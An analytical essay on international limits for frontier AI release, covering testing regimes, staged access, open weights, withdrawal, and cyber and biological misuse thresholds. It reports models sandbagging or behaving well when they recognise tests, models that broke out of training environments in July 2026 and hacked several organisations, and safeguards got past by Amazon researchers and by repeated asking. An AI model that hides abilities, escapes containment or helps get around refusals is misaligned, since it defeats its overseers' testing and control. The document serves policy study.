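The most detailed version is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code asks signatories to complete a full risk assessment before putting a covered model on the market. Testers should try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as people who might misuse it would, and signatories should check whether its safeguards survive deliberate attack. The code suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is enough for most risks and testing methods.

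Testing takes staff and computing power, and it delays release, which hurts most when a rival is about to release something similar. Testing can also be dangerous. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes OpenAI models that broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. A guideline that recommends more testing should therefore also recommend secure places to do it.

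Tests can miss things for ordinary reasons, such as a bug in the test software or too little time. A harder problem is that some frontier models can tell a test from real use. Such a model may hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which testers call sandbagging, so that it appears to be below a threshold it has crossed. It may also behave well because it has recognised the test, which makes the safeguards look better than they are.

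Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to use methods that reduce the risk of such deception, but no method removes it. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, train the model further on the task, which may bring out a hidden ability, or study its internal activity as well as its answers. The code provides for evaluators to have the access that the last two methods require, where appropriate. It also calls for a safety margin, so that a developer does not treat a model just below a threshold as safe. Monitoring after release remains necessary, because a good test result is weaker evidence when the model may have detected the test.

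### Testing by a government institute

A company is less tempted to interpret its results generously when outsiders do the testing. A government institute can also use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that company staff don't have, and it can compare models from different developers.

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Major developers have signed voluntary agreements that let CAISI test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June executive order adds a review in which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

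These 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", so the review is meant to start before even a limited release. The order sets no standard a model must meet by the end of the review, and it rules out using the review as the basis for a mandatory licence.

Whether this is voluntary in practice is doubtful, and the German Marshall Fund calls it only nominally voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, notes that the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the order, even though Anthropic had given the government a preview. A company deciding whether to take part knows that the government has this power and that taking part did not protect Anthropic.

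Some developers want a stronger arrangement. OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models and for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI has a good commercial reason to support a binding rule, since its competitors would have to follow it too, but that is not a reason to think the proposal is wrong.

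An international guideline has to account for several institutes testing the same model. If three institutes each took 30 days in turn, release would be delayed by three months. They could work at the same time or accept one another's results, but either approach means sharing sensitive information about the model's weaknesses with foreign governments that may want to exploit them. Conner adds that it is unclear whether the American framework would allow developers to share models with other governments.

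Qualified testers may also be scarce. Samwald and colleagues generally require independent outside evaluation, but let a signatory go ahead without it if a genuine search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption spares signatories a requirement they may be unable to meet, but if testers are scarce, outside testing could become the exception.

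### Release to vetted users and staged access

If a model is useful but too dangerous to offer to everyone, a developer can release it only to selected customers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The partners could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software, while anonymous attackers had no access to it.

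The US government has since promoted this kind of release. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The executive order also provides for officials to help developers choose which partners get covered models early.

Limiting release to a list of trusted partners disadvantages everyone left off it. A small hospital or a foreign bank may need to find its own vulnerabilities as much as a large technology company does. The Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and recommends that the government's standards institute write some, based on what an organisation does. Without criteria, companies with good connections are likely to get access first. In an international guideline, governments would also have to agree on who vets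 organisations abroad, and a list chosen entirely in Washington would be hard to present as a shared safety measure.

Vetting can fail if a partner's employee misuses the model or someone steals a partner's password. It is also hard to apply quickly. When the government told Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals off its two models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

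Staged access extends the same idea over time. The developer first gives access to a small group, watches what happens and then admits more people. Samwald and colleagues list it among their examples of safeguards, along with holding back a model's weights at first. The approach limits the damage from a mistake that testing missed, but it slows sales and delays benefits to the public.

However, an uneventful first stage may reveal very little about rare misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use a model for a serious attack. The chance that 5,000 early users include even one such person is about 5 percent, and probably lower because vetting is supposed to keep these people out. Among 10 million users, there would be around 100. Early stages are much better at revealing common problems, such as safeguards that block legitimate work or a trick for evading them that many users find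 by accident.

A guideline should make each expansion of access depend on evidence, such as the results of further attempts by experts to break the safeguards. If the only condition is that a few weeks have passed without trouble, staged access delays release with little safety benefit.

### Conditions for publishing weights

Because a developer cannot recall published weights, limits on open-weight models have to work before publication or not at all.

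A pre-release test has to cover more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. The developer of a hosted model can test the version customers will use, with its filters and monitoring, but the relevant version of an open-weight model is the most dangerous one a capable user could make by training it further. The safety margin also has to be larger, to allow for tools and training methods invented after release, because the published model will still be available then.

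Samwald and colleagues address open-weight release mainly through a general requirement that safeguards withstand attacks, including further training, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. A strict reading would stop a company from relying on the model's refusals to make a dangerous open-weight model acceptable. California has no separate condition for open weights. Its definition of deployment covers making a model available for others to copy or modify, so the same reporting duties apply as for a hosted model.

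A guideline could add a waiting period, in which the developer offers the model through its own servers before publishing the weights. It could also call for comparing the model with what people can already download, since holding back a model that adds no new dangerous ability achieves little. But each release may add only slightly to the one before, while ten of them together add a great deal. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a chosen year, avoids this problem, but the baseline becomes less realistic over time.

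Signatories to the EU code do not have to follow its rules for protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible for each company, since a thief would gain little, but one developer's decision to publish a model can lower the standard for many others.

Restricting open weights has substantial drawbacks. Researchers use open weights to study how models work, companies use them to keep data on their own machines, and countries without a frontier developer use them to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Some governments treat open models as part of national strategy, which makes a restriction on open weights the hardest limit to negotiate. It is also the easiest to undermine, because a single developer outside the guideline can openly release a comparable model.

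### Use inside the developer's company

Customers can't yet misuse a model that a company uses only for its own work, but an employee could misuse it, a thief could steal it, or the model could do damage while working with broad access to the company's systems. The breakouts of July 2026 all involved models in training or testing, before customers could misuse them.

Many rules don't cover internal use because they apply only from the moment of sale. The executive order describes a review before release to partners and sets no conditions on internal use. California's law also leaves internal use out of its definition of deployment, but covers it separately. Large developers must consider the risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company, including the risk that it gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential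 summary of their assessments every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

As written, Samwald and colleagues' text goes further. Signatories may continue to develop, use or sell a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Many companies' own safety policies also apply before release. OpenAI's, for example, required safeguards during development once a model reached its highest danger level, whatever the plans for release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of these policies by the research organisation METR, shows that most of them set conditions for halting development.

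Limits on internal use slow down research, including safety research, and may require a company to keep its best tool from its own engineers. They are also the hardest to check, because outsiders can see a public release but usually learn about internal use from the company or a whistleblower. A realistic guideline might ask for testing before a company gives its staff wide access to a model, and for regular confidential reports like those California requires.

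### Withdrawal after release

Developers can also promise to withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than they thought. Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy, and the Fable 5 case shows that it can happen quickly.

Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

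The withdrawal stopped any further misuse through this route, but it is unclear how much misuse it prevented. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a product over an ability that anyone could already get from other models.

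Customers lost access without warning. HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit that Legion, a legal technology company, filed after its staff in Canada were cut off. Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

The episode shows why a guideline should settle in advance what justifies a withdrawal. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of methods of evading safeguards. The proposed criteria are how much ability a method gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Fable 5's problem would apparently have scored low on the first criterion. The scale could also support a graduated response, in which a developer blocks one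 function or restricts access to vetted users again before shutting down the whole model. A promise of withdrawal is almost meaningless for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### The wording that existing instruments share

Frontier safety frameworks are published company policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 it had counted twelve developers with such policies, none of them Chinese. All twelve policies included safeguards on deployment, and eleven included protection for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests.

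Some companies' policies are worded much more strongly than others. OpenAI's policy was not to deploy a model at its "High" level until the risks were "sufficiently minimized". Amazon promised to apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crossed a threshold. xAI outlined measures that it "may utilize".

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. A developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment once a model crosses a yellow line, and suspend deployment or development once it crosses a red line. These limits are close to those the American companies wrote.

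| Instrument | Which models | Condition for release | Who judges | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Chosen by each developer | Safeguards once a model crosses a threshold; nine of twelve say when to halt | The developer | Eight of twelve say when to halt development |
| EU code | General-purpose models with systemic risk, currently above 10^25 operations | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Same condition as for release |
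| SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer, with civil penalties for violations | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
| US review | Above a classified cyber threshold | None; up to 30 days of government access | The NSA decides coverage | No conditions |
| Shanghai framework | Frontier models | No deployment past a red line | The developer | Suspension can extend to development |

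Under every instrument except the American review, a developer defines levels of dangerous capability in advance, tests a model against them before release, and adds safeguards as the model reaches each level. Under most of them, the developer also withholds the model if the safeguards are not good enough. Drafters could state this in two sentences, and developers in the United States, Europe and China would recognise it from documents they already use.

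The instruments do not share a definition of "good enough". Samwald and colleagues require risk levels that developers can measure, but let each signatory propose and justify its own. California's law does not set a level either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the EU's chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Although the chapter is more demanding than California's law, it also leaves developers to judge what is good enough.

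The US review is the exception because it gives the government information without requiring the developer to act on it. Companies can therefore accept it more easily than any of the other instruments, but it is also the hardest to turn into a release limit unless the government uses another power, as it did in June.

A shared guideline could have some legal effect in California almost immediately. State law requires large developers to publish how they incorporate international standards and industry-wide best practices into their frameworks, and the state can penalise them for not following what they publish. The annual review of the law's definitions must also consider the thresholds in international standards. If a guideline came to be recognised as an international standard or industry-wide best practice, a company could still reject its definition of acceptable risk, but would have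 to explain its own approach publicly.

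## Where to draw the line on cyber misuse

A developer that promises to prevent cyber misuse has to decide which requests count as misuse, and often it can't tell from the request alone. For example, a company's security staff might ask a model to find a security flaw in a piece of software and prove that the flaw is real, so that they can fix it. A criminal who wanted to break in could make the same request, and the model would do the same work.

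Defenders already gain a lot from using AI to find software flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and contributors to Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in its core in a month. If a guideline told AI developers to block all searches for flaws, defenders would lose much of this help, while attackers could still use models whose developers ignored the guideline.

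### Content, identity and ability

The most obvious way to draw the line is by the content of the request. A developer can train its model to refuse to write ransomware but explain how a famous attack worked, regardless of who asks. This requires no personal information and treats all users alike. But searching for unknown software flaws falls between these cases, and an attacker can lie about the purpose of a request or split a task into parts that look harmless.

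OpenAI uses several layers of content controls: it trains its models to refuse, runs automated filters on requests, and looks for abuse afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's refusals, leaving the other layers to catch it.

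A developer can also draw the line according to who is asking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for defenders. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, covers finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red gives access to specially trained models for authorised research, including testing whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

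It is easier to check who a user is than whether they have permission to test a system. A security consultant with a genuine passport and employer may still attack a network without its owner's permission, so vetted users should also have to state which systems they are allowed to test. Accounts can also change hands. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said in November that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models to people the developer has not approved.

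The remaining option is to restrict a model only if its measured ability exceeds a threshold. This spares weak models from pointless controls, but it doesn't tell the developer which requests to refuse or which users to trust. In practice, a guideline needs to consider ability, content and identity. Ability can determine which models need restrictions, the content of a request can determine what unverified users may get, and identity can determine who may get more.

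### Why filters need help from identity checks

A good filter is not enough. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

The filter flags 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 9 percent of its 10,940 flags are correct. The filter is accurate, but legitimate requests are so much more common that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the developer blocks everything the filter flags, it turns away nearly 10,000 legitimate requests every day. If staff instead spend five minutes checking each flag, the developer needs about 114 people working eight-hour days.

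Suppose the developer verifies security professionals and stops filtering their requests. Their accounts send 80 percent of the legitimate requests, but also 10 percent of the malicious ones, because some accounts are stolen and some professionals are dishonest.

| Each day | Filter on everyone | Verified users exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| Malicious requests caught | 950 | 855 |
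| Malicious requests missed | 50 | 145 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 30% |

Verification removes four-fifths of the false alarms, but nearly three times as many malicious requests get through. Putting the filter back on verified users would hardly help, since only about 1 percent of the requests it flagged would be malicious. Developers know who these users are, so it makes more sense to keep records of what they do, limit them to the systems they have declared, and close accounts that break the terms. The result depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, so a guideline that recommends vetted access should specify how carefully developers need to vet.

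### The thresholds developers have written

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include most of the large American developers. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) identifies two thresholds on which members' policies largely agree. A model reaches one when it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other when it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, as a major step up.

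The companies' own wording, as the Forum recorded it in January 2026, varies more than this suggests:

| Developer | What a model at the threshold can do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material uplift, beyond public tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
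| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish; or exploit critical new flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them; or cause widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft ("Critical") | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or help experts devise new strategies against hardened targets |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction |

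Several of these depend on undefined terms. The Forum admits that developers have to judge for themselves what "significant" uplift is, which makes their results hard to compare. It also admits that developers agree little on best practice in security. A target that one company considers hardened may look badly protected to another.

The thresholds also require different kinds of evidence. To apply Amazon's, a tester would ideally compare a group of people using the model with a group using only ordinary tools. Meta's first threshold is about whether the model can carry out an attack alone, so testing it requires no human participants. To apply Google DeepMind's, a tester has to estimate how much extra real-world harm would follow, which no laboratory test can measure directly. A shared guideline could most easily adopt Meta's first threshold, since an outside institute can test for it on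 a network it built.

### What current models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most useful public series of such tests. It uses short tasks that each test a single skill and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, as of April 2026, Anthropic's model completed 73 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. But the network was weakly defended, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

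AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The results, published on 1 December, were as follows:

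| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to remain a useful test for much longer.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. All 12 successes were on one network, so they show that the model is reliable there but are weaker evidence of how it would do elsewhere. Even so, a model that costs less than $200 to run can now break into a network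 that specialists tried to secure.

Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the "elite" ones. OpenAI's own experts watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, and the company rated it "Critical", the first model to reach that level. The rating is compatible with the failures Irregular found because OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, not most. Another company could reasonably rate the model differently on the same evidence.

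Any threshold also soon becomes outdated. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded this trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes, and began to reach the limits of the tests.

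Open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. If that gap held, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the gap may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. If it did hold, refusals would offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, declined a task, AISI's testers usually only had to ask again a few times before it complied.

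Attackers do not seem to need the best models yet. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of September, the NCSC had seen no increase in attacks comparable to the record rate of software repairs. By late November it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. This fits Rice and Lindsey Curtet's February 2025 prediction that AI would at first change the speed and number of attacks, and who could carry them out, more than the nature of the attacks.

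Most of the thresholds above concern new flaws, hardened targets or destructive attacks. A model could fall well below all of them and still help thousands of unskilled people break into badly maintained systems. The Forum raises the open question of whether to count the uplift to a single attacker or the total across a population of novices. A guideline could address this by asking developers to track actual misuse as well as test results.

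### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it thought software makers needed time to prepare. It gave the model to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them, and says Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits. The company also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

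The software developer and writer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) notes that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers with the same model could have found them too, and would have needed only a few that were still unfixed.

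The head start was short, however. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April. One company's restraint can therefore give defenders weeks or months, but a much longer head start would require an agreement among several developers.

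OpenAI took a narrower approach with GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model broadly on 3 September. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to add Daybreak Blue users later. The public got a useful general model sooner than they would have under Anthropic's approach, but this approach depends on the safeguards that separate ordinary use from advanced cyber work. OpenAI accepted that these safeguards would sometimes block legitimate defensive work.

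### The UN norms and how states have followed them

Governments began trying to agree on limits to hacking long before they began discussing frontier models. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote calling on all states to be guided by the norms.

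Under three of the norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The other eight are mostly about cooperation and good practice, such as helping to investigate criminals, protecting supply chains, respecting human rights and reporting software flaws responsibly.

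The norm against damaging infrastructure has a poor record. In the same month the General Assembly acted, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. In 2024, American agencies and their allies said Chinese state hackers had gained hidden access to energy, water and transport networks in the United States so they could disrupt those networks in a crisis. Russia and China have denied these accusations.

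Western governments have not always followed the spirit of the norms either. NotPetya relied partly on a hacking tool widely reported to have leaked from the US National Security Agency. The agency had used the underlying flaw for years before Microsoft learned of it, which is hard to reconcile with a norm on reporting flaws.

This evidence is incomplete because no UN body checks compliance, most public accusations come from Western governments, and nobody can count the attacks that states decided not to make. The infrastructure norm applies to activity that breaches a state's obligations under international law and intentionally causes damage, so a state could claim that the norm allows it to gain secret access without using it. The norms have given governments a shared standard to cite when they accuse one another, but there is little sign that they have stopped the most capable states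 from doing what those states consider important.

### Joint guidance by cyber agencies

National cyber agencies have found it easier to agree on defence. Eighteen countries supported the 2023 guidelines led by the American and British agencies, according to Tom's Guide's *Governments unveil new AI security rules*. China and Russia were not among them. The 20-page guidelines cover the secure design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems.

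On 1 May 2026, six agencies, including those of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, published guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI*, they advised organisations to use agents only for defined, low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, give them no more access than they need, monitor them continuously and require human approval at set points.

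The six agencies were much more specific than the heads of government at any AI summit, probably because they share technical knowledge and were advising others. Neither text requires an agency to give up any of its own operations. Both texts are good models for the technical part of a guideline, but they contain no threshold for dangerous ability. The 2026 advice may also restrain careful defenders more than attackers, who have no reason to keep their agents to low-risk tasks. An NCSC official similarly warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

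### Limits on criminals and limits on states

States that hack one another still have good reasons to support limits on criminal hacking. Criminals attack hospitals and companies in almost every country, so each government benefits when others act against them, and it can support these limits without giving up anything its own agencies use. Limits on state hacking, however, take away intelligence and military options. They are also very hard to verify, because a government would have to reveal its secret operations to prove it had stopped them. A state that keeps its promise may lose ground to one that secretly breaks it.

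The UN General Assembly adopted a legally binding convention against cybercrime in December 2024 without a vote, although Russia had first proposed it and many Western governments had been wary. The UN's norms on states' own conduct, however, are still voluntary. A separate 2015 understanding between Presidents Obama and Xi covered only hacking for commercial gain.

A guideline for frontier models would be most likely to win broad support if it asked developers to stop criminals and other unauthorised users from attacking systems, and did not mention what intelligence agencies do. But this boundary is not always clear, because some governments shelter criminal hackers or hire them, and a government can call a dissident a criminal. Vetted access raises a similar problem because Beijing may suspect that an American developer's list of trusted defenders includes American intelligence agencies.

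Leaving out states also leaves out the most dangerous attackers. The Forum found the same omission in company policies, which generally set no thresholds for how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use a model. Developers can still close accounts they trace to foreign state hackers without asking any government to promise anything about its own hackers.

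## Where to draw the line on biological misuse

Governments should find it easier to agree on limits for biology than for hacking, because nearly all of them have already banned biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its nearly 190 member states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling them. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires every state to keep such weapons from non-state groups. States routinely hack one another, but no government openly defends owning biological weapons. Few would gain from putting them within reach of more people, since a contagious disease can spread back to whoever released it.

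The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. An AI guideline could borrow the convention's ban, but its drafters would need their own way to check compliance.

### What makes the boundary hard to write

Under the convention, whether work is allowed depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon, even if the two projects share most of their methods. Police or regulators can at least investigate a laboratory's purpose, but an AI developer usually has to judge a user's purpose from only a request and some account details.

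Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the report includes five cases in which people used Anthropic's models for work that could have supported biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help enhancing dangerous viruses, which scientists also do to learn how a pandemic might start. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of research with both peaceful and harmful uses, associated with "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", but did not conclude that an attack was close. A government can therefore support the ban on biological weapons and still want AI's help with research that other governments find alarming.

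Rules about which questions a chatbot should refuse do not fit specialised biological models, which developers train on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and which may produce a molecular design instead of an answer in English. The EU code covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes specialised ones, however capable. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Bettelheim and Owens also cite researchers from six universities who warned that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments.

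RAND, an American research organisation, notes that biological software generally requires specialist knowledge, but that AI agents may let people with much less expertise use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that an agent and a biological tool may have abilities together that testers don't see when they examine each separately. A guideline that covered only chatbots, or called for testing each model only on its own, would miss these risks.

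A precise public list is also riskier here than it was for missiles, because spelling out the forbidden help could show an attacker which steps are hardest and which questions are worth asking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that even reporting on safety tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI, and proposes three tiers of disclosure.

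A guideline can safely be precise about some things. Export-control groups already publish lists of dangerous organisms, and naming an organism reveals much less than naming the step at which most attempts fail. The guideline could publicly list the kinds of harm and organism it covers and leave examples of forbidden requests to a restricted annex. But governments would have to decide who may read the annex. China is unlikely to endorse an annex it can't see, and the annex becomes less secure with every government that receives it.

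### How developers word their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that six large developers used variations of the same threshold. A model reaches it by significantly helping people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Some developers also have a separate threshold for models that help experts.

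The two thresholds address different dangers. Helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, probably with a known disease. Helping experts could lead to a new weapon worse than any existing one.

The wording of the thresholds below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and, for the other two companies, METR's December 2025 comparison. Most of the thresholds also cover chemical weapons.

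| Developer | Help to a novice | Help to an expert | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Replaces the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon | For experts, the best AI models of 2023 |
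| OpenAI, May 2026 | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, completes the whole process without human help | For novices, the tools of 2021 |
| Microsoft ("Critical") | Significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known threat | Gives an expert meaningful help in developing a highly dangerous new threat | No fixed year |
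| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | No generative AI |

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to an attacker's resources, not skill, so a poor but highly trained biologist would count. The company issued a newer version in April 2026 that adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, according to an update to an older announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

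The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In May 2025, Amazon's threshold compared a model with the research and tools publicly available at the time. A new model that is far more helpful than anything that existed in 2021, but no better than one anyone can already download, could cross OpenAI's novice threshold without crossing Amazon's. A common guideline would need one baseline. As with open-weight releases, a fixed year is safer, because a dangerous capability is no less dangerous to the public when several models have it.

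As with cyber misuse, the Forum did not define "significant" uplift. It recommended that developers consider several obstacles together, including getting materials and equipment, because someone who has the information still needs a laboratory.

The expert thresholds are harder to test. To apply Anthropic's threshold directly, a tester would have to show that a team with the model could do what otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Nobody can complete that experiment safely, so developers have to rely on partial tasks and expert opinion.

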